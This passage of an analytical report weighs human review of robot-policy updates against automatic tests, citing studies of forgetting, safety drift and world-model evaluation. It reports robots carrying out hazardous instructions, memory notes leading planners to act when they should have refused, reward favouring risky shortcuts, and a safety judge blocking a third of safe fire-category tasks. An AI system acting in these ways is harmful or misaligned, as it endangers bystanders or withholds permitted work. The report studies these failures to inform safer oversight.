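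A robot restocking shops did less well. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) reports that one batch round raised a humanoid's success at shelving bags of crisps from 16 to 21 out of 50. But the most bags it shelved in a row without a manual reset fell from four to one, so a shop owner might reasonably have preferred the old version.

### How quickly a frozen robot falls behind

Waiting for review does more harm if the installed version is getting worse in the meantime, but time alone seems to do little damage. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) retested two frozen policies on three tasks after two months, during which its test stations had run for about 200 hours. Changes in success rates ranged from a fall of six percentage points to a rise of two, with 50 trials per result. The stations limited the force on the joints and kept the same scenes throughout, so this is evidence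 about an ageing robot in a stable place, whereas a home changes more in two months.

A sudden change to the hardware can be far worse. In *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment*, a policy for four precise tasks succeeded within six tries 88.8% of the time on a correctly calibrated robot. That fell to 7.5% when the researchers made the joints move to slightly wrong positions, and to 5.0% when they shifted the joint sensors instead. A ring-assembly policy that succeeded 95% of the time on its original workstation succeeded 70% of the time on one uncalibrated workstation and 10% on another.

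The researchers chose demanding tasks and introduced the faults themselves, so the results show how much damage a fault can do but not how often faults happen. In simulations, Cui and colleagues found that everyday drift reduced performance by less than two percentage points. These findings suggest that a robot that does not learn in use loses most of its ability after an event such as a knock or a move, and little from gradual change over weeks.

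Repairing the robot is often a better response to such events than changing its policy. *Physical AI* warns that retraining after every deviation could teach a policy to compensate for a machine that is wearing out. The robot might then seem to work normally until the worn part fails.

Another option is to build a limited ability to adapt into the reviewed version. The robots in *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* use recordings of their own failed attempts to correct for a hardware fault, without changing the policy's weights. After at most two attempts, success on the uncalibrated workstations rose from 70% to 90% and from 10% to 50%. A maker could have people review this ability once, and each robot could then adjust without waiting for an update. But a robot has to fail first, which the researchers caution may be unacceptable where one failure could cause irreversible damage.

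### How long a review takes

No robot maker appears to have published how long its staff take to review a policy, but researchers have reported how long testing takes. Zhou and colleagues say a thorough evaluation of one version can easily take several days. Comparing OpenVLA, a widely used robot policy, with competing policies took more than 2,500 trials and over 100 hours of human labour.

Automation considerably shortens the time needed to run trials. At the stations that Zhou and colleagues built, one learned program judges whether the robot succeeded and another puts the objects back. A station can run 500 trials a day and needs a person's help about three times. At that rate, 2,500 trials would take one station five days, or five stations one day.

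Review time also depends on what reviewers are looking for. The 120 phone-packing trials described above, at roughly four minutes each, would take two robots about four hours and are enough to notice a jump from 79% to 98%. Testers need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a fault that appears once in 1,000 tasks. Those trials would take one automated station six days, while a fleet working at the pace of the 96 robots could finish them in a little over two hours.

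People then have to study the results and decide, and they may ask for trials that are slow to set up, such as a hand reaching into the box at different moments. A careful review with modest equipment might plausibly take a week. A company with a large test fleet might need only a day or two.

### A week's delay weighed against a harmful fault

The phone-packing results allow an estimate of how many more tasks fail because of such a delay. If each of the 96 robots does 100 tasks a day, close to the 102 attempts per robot in the actual run, the fleet does 9,600 tasks a day. About 2,000 of them fail with the old policy, and about 160 with the new one. Each day of waiting therefore leads to about 1,840 more failed tasks, and a week leads to about 12,880.

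The risk of immediate release is harder to estimate, because nobody has measured how often a retrained robot policy contains a dangerous fault. The five candidates that ROBO-COP rejected had fallen short on performance, which is a different matter. The next three numbers are therefore assumptions chosen for illustration:

- There is a 5% chance that the new version has a dangerous fault that review would have caught.
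- Such a fault causes one harmful event per 1,000 tasks.
- The maker takes two days to detect the fault and withdraw the version.

The fleet does 19,200 tasks in two days, so a faulty version would cause about 19 harmful events. Given a 5% chance that the version is faulty, the expected number is 0.96. Immediate release avoids 12,880 failed tasks, so it is the better choice only if one harmful event is less bad than about 13,400 failed tasks. If a failed packing job wastes a dollar's worth of a worker's time, the harmful event would have to cost less than about $13,400. A smashed phone would cost less than that, but a badly broken hand probably wouldn't.

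In general,

break-even = (d × g) / (p × h × t)

- d is the length of the review in days.
- g is the gain in the success rate, here 0.192.
- p is the chance of a dangerous fault that review would catch.
- h is the number of harmful events per task if the fault is present.
- t is the number of days before the maker withdraws the faulty version.

The break-even point does not depend on the number of robots or tasks per day, because increasing either raises the loss from waiting and the harm from a fault in the same proportion. The assumed 100 tasks a day therefore affects only the totals. The other assumptions affect the break-even point a great deal, and each row below changes one of them while keeping the rest the same.

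| Assumption changed | Failed tasks from waiting | Expected harmful events from immediate release | Failed tasks per harmful event at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,880 | 0.96 | 13,400 |
| Review takes one day | 1,840 | 0.96 | 1,900 |
| The old policy already succeeds 98.3% of the time, and the update removes every remaining failure | 1,120 | 0.96 | 1,200 |
| The chance of a dangerous fault is 1% | 12,880 | 0.19 | 67,000 |
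| The fault causes one harmful event per 10,000 tasks | 12,880 | 0.096 | 134,000 |
| The maker withdraws the version after the first harmful event | 12,880 | 0.05 | 258,000 |

A higher figure in the last column favours immediate release. The case for it is strongest when the maker detects injuries quickly, and the original assumption of two days may be too pessimistic, since a maker would hardly overlook 19 injuries. But to stop after the first injury, the maker has to hear about it at once, connect it with the update and reach every robot. That is realistic in a warehouse with staff on hand, but the owner of a home robot may never report a bruised wrist. Sending the update to a few robots first would also reduce the expected harm, though most of the fleet would wait longer for the improvement.

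The case for review gets stronger as a policy matures. An update that lifts success from 79% to 98% is worth having quickly, but afterwards fewer than 2% of tasks are left to improve. Frequent releases also strengthen the case for review. If the same 19-point gain arrives in ten small updates and each waits a week, the delay still causes 12,880 failed tasks, because every improvement arrives a week later. But releasing them immediately creates ten chances of a dangerous fault instead of one. If each update carries the same 5% risk, the expected number of harmful events rises to 9.6 and the break-even point falls to about 1,340 failed tasks per harmful event. Smaller updates may well be less risky, but they would have to be ten times less risky to cancel this effect.

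The calculation also assumes that the installed version is safe. If it is injuring people and the update would stop that, each day of review means more injuries as well as more failed tasks, and a week's wait could do more harm than the fault reviewers are looking for.

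## Whether learning in use weakens safe behaviour

The calculation above assumed a 5% chance that an update makes a robot dangerous. Nobody knows the true figure, but experiments show how updates can do this without any attacker. New training can overwrite a safe habit, a riskier movement can score higher, and a harmless skill can carry over to a situation where it does damage. Most of the evidence comes from simulation or laboratory training, and very little from robots that kept learning at work.

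### Forgetting a safe habit

Suppose the packing robot has learned to pause when a hand reaches into the carton. It then spends a month on night shifts, when nobody is near, and the server retrains its policy on recordings from those shifts. The same weights produce both the packing and the pause, so a change that improves the packing can weaken the pause without anyone noticing until the robot returns to the day shift.

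On real robot arms, skills can disappear this way very quickly. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, on five tasks in turn: stacking bowls, hanging up a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. They scored each task out of 100, with partial credit. Separate policies for each task averaged 86.9, while the policy that learned all five in turn averaged 31.4 at the end. It scored 85 at pushing the box, the last task it learned, but 20 at stacking bowls and 0 at hanging up the cup.

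The usual remedy is experience replay, which mixes old recordings into the new training. When about one training batch in five came from earlier tasks, the average rose to 97.2. A store of old recordings one tenth the size still prevented any average loss on the earlier tasks.

In a longer test, however, Zhu and colleagues alternated between one-armed and two-armed tasks. At the original replay rate, training on one-armed tasks badly damaged the two-armed skills, because it taught the policy to keep the second arm idle. They fixed this by replaying more old recordings and choosing two-armed ones twice as often. They could fix it because they were testing the two-armed tasks and saw the scores fall.

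Large pretrained policies also forget less than small ones. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compared the two on simulated tasks, with 2% of the old data replayed during training. Success on earlier tasks fell by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points for the pretrained models and by 40 to 50 for small policies trained from scratch. Without replay, the two pretrained models' success rates fell by about 70 and 75 points on one set of tasks.

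Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) saw almost no forgetting in *Simple Recipe Works*, even without old data. On three sets of simulated tasks, average success on earlier tasks fell by at most one point, and on one set it rose. They combined a large pretrained model, reinforcement learning from the policy's own latest attempts, and a small trained correction added to the frozen original weights. Leaving out any one of the three caused much more forgetting.

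Fleets can therefore protect old skills fairly well. Learning While Deploying, for example, already mixes old recordings with new ones. But all these experiments measured task performance, and a robot that no longer pauses for hands can still stack bowls as well as before. Replaying old recordings preserves the pause only if they include hands in cartons.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated robots forget safety rules. In one test, an arm did a series of household tasks near a coffee mug that it must not tip over. One learner, CPO, is designed to keep such violations below a limit. Its violations jumped when the task changed from turning a tap to pressing a button, although the rule about the mug had not changed. They jumped again when the arm later returned to the button, a task it had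 already learned. In a real kitchen, the arm would tip the mug over more often after each of these changes until further training reduced the violations.

For very small problems, a mathematical proof can rule out this kind of forgetting. *SafeAdapt* (2026) describes a method that calculates a region of weights in which a policy provably keeps its safe behaviour, then keeps every update inside that region. The guarantee has to cover every safety-critical situation, so the method works only where the situations and actions form a finite list. It can't yet provide this guarantee for a robot that works from camera images in a kitchen.

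### Scores that leave safety out

Even a robot that forgets nothing can learn to take risks. Suppose a robot carries tea to a table where someone is sitting. Going around the person takes 250 steps, and reaching past their elbow takes 200. RECAP's reward is −1 per step, so the shorter route earns 50 points more. If the arm bumps the elbow once in 200 trips but the tea still arrives, the bump doesn't lower the reward for that trip. Practice will therefore favour the shorter route.

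Policies that learn by imitation have a related weakness. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field, give the standard training objective for vision-language-action models. For one demonstration, the quantity that training reduces is

loss = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l)

- aₜ is the movement the demonstrator made at moment t.
- o≤ₜ is everything the robot has sensed up to that moment.
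- l is the written instruction.
- π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l) is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's movement.

The imitation loss falls as the policy matches the demonstrator more closely, and no term in it measures harm. If the demonstrators kept clear of people's elbows, the policy may copy that too, but the loss gives this caution no more weight than the angle of the robot's wrist. Later practice scored only on success and speed can then gradually remove the caution.

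Coursey and colleagues measured the effect of the training score with a simulated two-legged runner. The robot's reward depended mainly on its forward speed, but it was supposed to stay below 3.2 metres per second. It repeatedly lost a leg and got it back, so it had to keep adapting. The violation score in the table counts the moments when the robot exceeded the speed limit, averaged across its states of damage.

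| What the training took into account | Reward | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 2,079 | 7,368 |
| Progress, with protection against forgetting | 2,037 | 6,423 |
| Progress, with a limit on speeding (CPO) | 1,536 | 496 |
| Progress, with a penalty for speeding and protection against forgetting | 1,631 | 393 |

The robot trained on progress alone earned about a third more reward than CPO, but its violation score was 15 times as high. Protection against forgetting made little difference by itself, because the robot had never learned the speed limit and so had no safe behaviour to preserve. Safety and reward conflict directly in this experiment, since running faster always earns more. The conflict will be weaker in many real tasks, but most paid work rewards speed to some extent.

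The robots in Learning While Deploying got faster at the long tasks, but completion times alone can't show whether they became more skilful or moved with less care.

### Useful skills in dangerous places

A household robot that has learned through practice to put pans on a hob can start a fire with the same movement if someone asks it to put a power bank there. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robot policies distinguish between such safe and dangerous tasks.

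Their benchmark pairs each safe task with a hazardous one that needs much the same movement in the same kind of scene. For example, the safe task may be to put a power bank on a tray, and the hazardous one to put it on a hob. The pairing matters because a clumsy robot can look safe simply by failing. If a robot can do the safe task, it probably has the skill to do the hazardous one, so its refusal or failure is stronger evidence of safe behaviour.

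The full collection has 51 hazardous tasks in seven categories: food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, personal injury and electricity. For the main test, Chen and colleagues chose ten pairs that covered all seven. They trained four vision-language-action models on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe tasks only, then ran about 150 safe and 150 hazardous trials per pair in simulation. They counted completed tasks and also trials that reached a "commit" point, such as a fork arriving at a socket, after which the harm was about to happen. They included the second count because a robot that drops the fork at the last moment has not refused the task. The table averages their results over the ten pairs.

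| Model | Safe tasks completed | Hazardous tasks completed | Hazardous tasks that reached the commit point |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

The more capable models completed more of both the safe and the hazardous tasks. Each model also completed more of both as it trained. π0, for example, was trained without any demonstrations of hazardous tasks. Early in training, it poured a flammable liquid onto a hot surface or flame in 1% of trials. By the end, it did so in 31% and completed the safe version in 30%.

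Chen and colleagues then ran π0 on a real Franka Panda arm with five families of tasks. Each family had two safe instructions and one hazardous one, with 100 trials per instruction. The hazardous instructions involved handing a dangerous object to a baby, pushing a utensil into a power strip, mishandling a cigarette, mixing cleaning products and throwing away valuables. The baby was a soft mannequin, the power strip had no mains power and the cigarette was unlit. After training on safe tasks only, the robot completed 46.0% of the safe trials and 39.6% of the hazardous ones.

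π0 had not lost a safe habit in these tests, because nothing suggests that it had one. The early version did little harm because it could do very little at all. A maker therefore can't assume that a robot with a clean record will keep it after an update, even if the update only makes the robot better at its job.

The experiment tested one round of training on demonstrations in a laboratory, so it doesn't show what happens as a fleet learns in the field. But fleet training is also meant to raise success at ordinary tasks, and rewarding success doesn't teach a robot when to refuse. The risk also depends on somebody giving a hazardous instruction, which a child might do, or an adult who hasn't noticed that the hob is on.

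### When the memory changes and the weights don't

A robot can also become less safe through what it remembers. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that plan a household robot's actions. The models' weights stayed fixed. After each task, the system saved a short note about what had worked, and it added the three most relevant notes to the model's instructions for the next task.

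Zhao and colleagues had seven models build up memories from 269 harmless household tasks, then gave them 269 hazardous ones, all in simulation. Another language model judged the results. On average, the models carried out 22.5% of the hazardous tasks before they had any memories and 30.2% with memories from the harmless tasks. The rate rose for every model, by between 3 and 12 percentage points.

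In one example, the instruction was to pour water from a mug onto an alarm clock and turn the clock on. The system retrieved notes that advised locating an object before using it and focusing on the objects the task required. This is good advice for nearly any household task, but it doesn't mention water near electrical devices.

Three people inspected the cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and assigned each to its main cause. In the household tests, the shares varied by model:

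- In 37% to 53% of cases, the notes described an action that is harmless in some settings and dangerous in others, such as lighting something.
- In 19% to 43%, they gave a general routine, such as opening a container and putting an object inside, which the model followed when it should have refused.
- In 18% to 39%, they mainly helped the model write its plan in the correct format, so it could carry out a task that it had previously failed for technical reasons.

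The last group closely resembles the HazardArena results, because the model had become more competent but no more likely to attempt harmful actions. In the other two groups, the notes made the model more likely to act when it should have refused.

Longer instructions can themselves change how a language model behaves, so Zhao and colleagues also tested replacing the notes with general instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 21.2% of hazardous tasks without the notes, 27.9% with them and 23.4% with the general instructions. Four other models showed a similar pattern. The content of the notes therefore caused most of the increase.

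These models only planned actions in a simulated house and didn't control a physical arm. They date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may refuse more reliably. Even so, the study is a warning for any maker that freezes a robot's weights and lets its memory grow, because testing the robot with an empty memory would not reveal the problem.

### Training safety alongside the task

Supporters of continuous learning can reply that developers should train robots to be safe as well as useful. Chen and colleagues tried this by adding one demonstration of refusal for each safe demonstration. In each refusal, the robot began the harmless part of a hazardous task, approached the objects, then returned to its resting position before the commit point. A computer generated the refusals, so nobody had to steer a robot towards danger. The table shows how π0 performed on the real arm with and without them.

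| Task family | Safe tasks completed, without refusals | Safe tasks completed, with refusals | Hazardous tasks completed, without refusals | Hazardous tasks completed, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing objects to a baby | 89% | 83% | 82% | 0% |
| Inserting objects into an outlet | 33% | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 55% | 33% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29% | 31% | 17% | 1% |
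| Discarding valuables | 42% | 35% | 41% | 0% |
| Mean | 46.0% | 47.4% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

The robot completed 198 of the 500 hazardous trials before the training and two afterwards. Its average success at safe tasks hardly changed. This is strong evidence that training can make a robot much safer without making it less useful.

The test results are weaker evidence that the robot learned what danger is, because the refusals it was trained on came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests. In simulation, refusal training cut π0's rate of hazardous completions from 33% to 4%, and most of the remaining failures involved pairs of scenarios that looked alike, such as handing a baby a safe object or a dangerous one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training can teach a robot to recognize the surface features of hazardous scenes. The robot might therefore miss a hazard with unfamiliar features.

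The tests also included a separate vision-language model that judged each task and could stop the arm. The best-documented judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but it also stopped a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. It caught none of the property hazards, and in one case it classed throwing valuables into a bin as harmless and approved the task.

Reinforcement learning has a more general way to include safety. Developers write a cost for each hazard and train the policy to

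maximize R(π), subject to Cⱼ(π) ≤ dⱼ for j = 1, …, m

Here R(π) is the expected reward of policy π, Cⱼ(π) is its expected cost from hazard j, dⱼ is the highest expected cost people will accept from that hazard, and m is the number of hazards listed. Suppose a shop's developers define one cost for moving fast near people and another for spilling liquids, so m is 2. If the robot learns to save time by leaving the freezer door ajar, neither cost rises, and the training rewards the shortcut.

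The limits also apply only on average. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of robots that improve themselves, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that a limit on expected cost can still permit individual violations. For example, a robot limited to an average of one spill per thousand trips can stay within that limit even if each spill scalds someone.

Safety training can also make a robot less useful. In the coffee-mug test, Coursey and colleagues' method avoided the jumps in violations when tasks changed, but the arm completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO. Zhao and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added memories of refusing harmful requests. In web tasks, these memories limited the rise in harmful actions, but the model also refused more harmless requests and completed fewer of them. The refusals in HazardArena show that a large loss of usefulness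 isn't inevitable.

Makers can add new hazards to the training as they discover them, and a large fleet will encounter new hazards sooner than a single robot would. But somebody has to recognize each hazard first. If an operator marks the freezer job as a success because the shelves are full, the recording becomes another example for the fleet to copy. Safety training does not reliably protect against hazards that nobody has listed, and the robot meanwhile keeps getting better at the movements that cause them.

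### Safety drift over many updates

Safety drift is a slow decline in safety that checks on single updates can miss, as in the earlier example of the reaching hand. The phone-packing policy that got worse after learning on eight robots shows that an update can reduce skill, but we can't tell from its success rate whether it also became less safe.

Zhao and colleagues tested the household models after every 20 tasks as their memories grew. The share of hazardous tasks the models carried out rose quickly at first and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting level by itself. In a longer run on web tasks, one model's share rose from about 52% to just over 55% across more than 800 tasks.

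Even if safety doesn't decline, the risk adds up. Zhou and colleagues express this in their survey as a bound:

Pr(at least one violation in K rounds) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

A round is one cycle of learning and use, and δₖ is an upper limit on the chance of a physical violation in round k. If a maker shows that each nightly round carries at most a 0.1% chance of a violation, these limits add up to a bound of 36.5% for a year. If the chance is exactly 0.1% each night and the nights are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a year is about 31%. A limit that sounds strict for one update can therefore allow a large risk over a year. The maker also has to keep each night's limit valid as the policy, the robot and its surroundings change, and an estimate made for last month's policy may no longer hold.

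Nobody appears to have published a measurement of safety across a long series of updates on real robots at work. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They trained a policy in varied simulations, then let it keep adapting on a real robot. The training limited a safety cost and penalized changes to weights that had mattered earlier. They report that the robot forgot less and kept its average safety cost under control in the conditions tested. Learning on a real robot therefore doesn't have to weaken safety, at least for a hazard that the developers measure. The result doesn't extend to hazards that the safety cost leaves out, or to months of updates in a customer's home.

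A maker with a large fleet could fill this gap by freezing some robots, letting others learn in similar workplaces, and comparing the two groups' injuries and near misses. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing immediately after each update, because a good final average can hide a dangerous period. They also recommend returning to earlier conditions to check that safety has lasted.

Incomplete records can also make a robot look safer than it is. If they leave out the times a person stepped in, a robot that people keep rescuing will appear safe on its own. A runtime safety layer can create the same false impression, because it may keep the robot from hitting anyone while the policy's commands become more dangerous. The maker would see this only by logging both the movement the policy commanded and the one the robot made.

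## Whether automatic tests can replace human reviewers

Much of a human reviewer's work is counting how often a new version succeeds and how often it does harm, and an automatic acceptance test can do this equally well. But a few hundred trials provide very little information about rare injuries, whether a person or a computer does the counting.

### What a run of successes establishes

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the policy that learned from 96 robots packed the phone in 118 of 120 trials, or 98.3%. Another 120 trials would probably give a slightly different score, so careful testers report a range that allows for luck. Many use a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for learned simulators, gives it as

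[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

- p is the share of trials that succeeded, here 0.983.
- n is the number of trials, here 120.
- z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, which means that intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

Wilson's interval for the improved policy's success rate is 94.1% to 99.5%. A simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 96.0% to 100.6%, which includes impossible rates above 100%. *VoLo* (2026), a study of long robot tasks, uses Wilson's interval because the simpler one is unreliable for small samples with rates near 0 or 1. The starting policy succeeded in 95 of 120 trials, which gives an interval of 71.1% to 85.5%. The two intervals are far apart, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to luck.

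Smaller improvements take more trials to detect. A second survey, *Physical AI*, calculates that testers need about 356 trials of each version for an 80% chance of telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one. Testers can't stop an ordinary test as soon as the new version is ahead, because a version that is no better could then pass through a lucky streak. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test that allows early stopping without raising the error rate, and it needs up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier tests of this kind.

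Harm is much harder to measure than success, because a good robot may cause none during the test. If the true rate of harmful events is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when r is about 3/n, so after n harmless trials a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. For 20 trials this limit is 15%, close to the exact figure of about 14% that *Physical AI* takes from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 120 harmless trials the limit is 2.5%, so a robot that proved to be an excellent packer in those trials might still hurt someone in almost one task out of 40.

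The table shows how many harmless trials a maker needs to rule out various rates of harm. The last column assumes 96 robots that each do 100 tasks a day.

| Rate of harmful events to rule out | Harmless trials needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 | A third of a day |
| 1 in 10,000 tasks | 30,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100,000 tasks | 300,000 | 31 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 tasks | 3,000,000 | 10 months |

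Even the 31-day test sets a modest standard, because at one harmful event per 100,000 tasks, this fleet would still have one about every ten days. If a single harmful event happens during the test, the maker needs about 474,000 trials, or 49 days, to support the same claim.

These figures also assume that each trial is independent and resembles real use. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory, each job starts from whatever state the earlier jobs left, so counting jobs as separate trials would make the results look more certain than they are. The 120 phone-packing trials on two robots provide little evidence about a third robot whose camera sits at another angle. 300,000 tasks on a night shift, with nobody near the robots, provide no evidence about how the robots behave when someone reaches into a carton.

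### When a new version starts the count again

A maker that releases a new policy every night will never finish a 31-day test of any version before replacing it. It can keep using evidence from the old version only if it can put a limit on how much the new one differs.

Some updates are easy to test. Suppose an update adds a stored skill that runs only when the robot sees a pouch, pouches make up 1% of its tasks, and its behavior on all other tasks is unchanged. If the skill did harm once in 1,000 pouches, it would add one harmful event per 100,000 tasks. To rule out a larger increase, the maker needs 3,000 harmless trials with pouches instead of 300,000 across all tasks.

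Retraining a shared network offers no such boundary, since it may slightly change every movement. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian inference, a statistical method that can carry evidence over from an old system to its replacement. The method gives the most pessimistic conclusion that follows from any starting belief that fits the available evidence. But it needs evidence that the replacement is "no worse" than the old system, which is what the maker of a retrained policy is trying to find out. Evidence about a runtime safety layer outside the network does carry over.

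### Releasing an update only if it is probably better

A maker could settle for a weaker guarantee, that each update is probably no worse than the version it replaces. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, introduced a rule for this:

release the new policy only if L ≥ ρ

- ρ is the average reward the new policy has to reach, usually an estimate of the old policy's average.
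- L is a lower confidence bound on the new policy's average reward. The method of calculating it allows at most a chance δ, such as 5%, that L is higher than the true average.

If the new policy is not good enough, the program reports "no solution found" and the old policy stays in use. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies a similar rule to a driving policy that keeps learning.

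In the phone-packing results, with L as the lower end of the Wilson interval, the 96-robot policy passes because its lower bound of 94.1% is well above the old policy's score of 79.2%. The policies from four and eight robots fail, as they should. The 16-robot policy succeeded in 104 of 120 trials, which gives a lower bound of 79.4%, so it passes by 0.2 percentage points. However, the old policy's score also comes from only 120 trials, and the 16-robot policy would not pass a comparison that allows for chance in both scores at 95% confidence. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) avoids this problem by putting the lower bound on the difference between the two policies.

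Thomas and colleagues wanted to judge a new policy before running it, using only recordings of older ones. Their method weights each recorded attempt by the probability that the new policy would have made the same sequence of choices, divided by the probability under the old policy. This works for short tasks, but in a four-minute robot task with 240 choices, if the new policy were just 10% more likely to make each recorded choice, the weight would be 1.1²⁴⁰, or more than eight billion. One recording would outweigh all the others, so a robot maker would usually have to run the new policy in trials.

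The guarantee also assumes that conditions after release match those in the test data, which would no longer be true if someone rearranged a kitchen. The data for the final test must play no part in choosing the candidate, so Thomas and colleagues set aside four-fifths of their recordings for that test. They tried the method on a small grid puzzle, a simulated car on a hill and the selection of online advertisements. It wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, well below the 5% they allowed. None of these problems involved a physical robot.

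The rule's greatest weakness for this purpose is that it applies only to average reward. Thomas and colleagues call a policy "safe" if its expected reward is probably no lower than the baseline's, but such a policy could still injure someone. Suppose an update raises packing success from 79% to 98% but also makes the arm strike a hand once in 1,000 tasks. A test of 120 trials would have an 89% chance of including no such strike, so even a huge penalty for striking hands would usually leave the test score unchanged.

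A maker could apply the rule to harm separately and require 300,000 harmless trials before each release, but this would also block most good updates. A policy that did harm once in 200,000 tasks, half the permitted rate, would have a 22% chance of passing.

Testing many updates in a row weakens the guarantee still further. The original paper put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ, regardless of k. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to kδ. With δ at 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 updates, so it guarantees nothing. To keep the limit at 5% over a year of nightly updates, the maker would have to set δ at about 0.014% for each update. The 3 in the 3/n rule would then become 8.9, and the fleet would need three months of harmless trials to approve one night's update.

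### Testing in simulators and learned world models

Simulation could supply trials in these numbers, and proposals for a verification gate usually rely on it for testing. In a conventional simulator, engineers program the physics and build each scene. A learned world model is instead a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will see after each movement. The policy chooses a movement based on the predicted images, the model predicts the next images, and this repeats until the task ends. These tests can't injure anyone, and a new scene may need only an edited photograph.

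*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most relevant test of this idea for safety. The researchers adapted a video generator to predict what four cameras on a two-armed robot would see, then compared its predictions for eight policies with more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would reduce one policy's performance more than a new background or a stray toy on the table would.

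The researchers then used the model to look for dangerous behaviour. An AI system proposed scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, and another checked that each was a useful test. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop's lid on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. A simulator can therefore find real dangers before anyone gets hurt. It gives weaker evidence that none remain, especially as each simulated episode lasted only eight seconds and the model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere.

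Other studies also report good agreement between predicted and real success rates. The usual measure is correlation, which is 1 when plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.98 for six policies, but its world model received each policy's sequence of movements in advance, so the policies never had to react to a wrong prediction. *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 across 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other world models, so agreement depends heavily on the model.

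A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predicted success rates are accurate. The line fitted to ProWorld's results predicts about 10% success for a policy that always fails in reality. The figure would be 18% if ProWorld's training data included no recordings of failures. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) and *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that policies scored higher in the model than on the real robot. Overestimating success is the more dangerous error in a release test, because a bad update may pass.

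*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models more severely. Most of its comparisons used a conventional simulator, which can repeat each scene exactly, as the reference. It compared five policies on the same task, which is closer to choosing between version 12 and version 13 than comparing results across easy and hard tasks would be. The best model's success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with the reference rates, compared with 0.94 for a rerun of the reference simulator. None of the models reliably predicted the stage of a task at which each policy tended to fail.

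The models also underestimated how much small changes in a scene matter. In one example, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted that the rate would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. The models understated the size of the change in 95.2% of all such comparisons. A maker relying on them could easily conclude that a policy is safe in a wider range of kitchens than it is.

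A maker can correct for such errors by testing some scenes both in simulation and on a real robot. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use this estimate:

real success ≈ average success in simulation + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired scenes

A maker can estimate how often a policy will succeed in reality by testing it in many simulated scenes, then correcting the result using a smaller set of scenes tried both in simulation and in reality. If the policy succeeds in 90% of the simulated scenes, but does 8 percentage points worse in reality than in simulation on the paired scenes, the estimate is 82%. The method gives valid confidence intervals even with a poor simulator, but then it doesn't reduce the number of real trials needed. With good physics simulators, it reduced that number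 by 20% to 25%. That helps with a 120-trial test, but it wouldn't make a 300,000-trial test practical every night. The reduction may be smaller for rare harms, because a few hundred paired scenes may contain no harmful event on which to base a correction.

A person or an automatic judge also has to decide whether each trial succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 AI models as judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best model had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it judged correctly) of 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing. When success depended on physical contact, as in assembling small parts, no model scored above 0.60. The models also tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear. The test did not include the largest models of 2026, which may do better.

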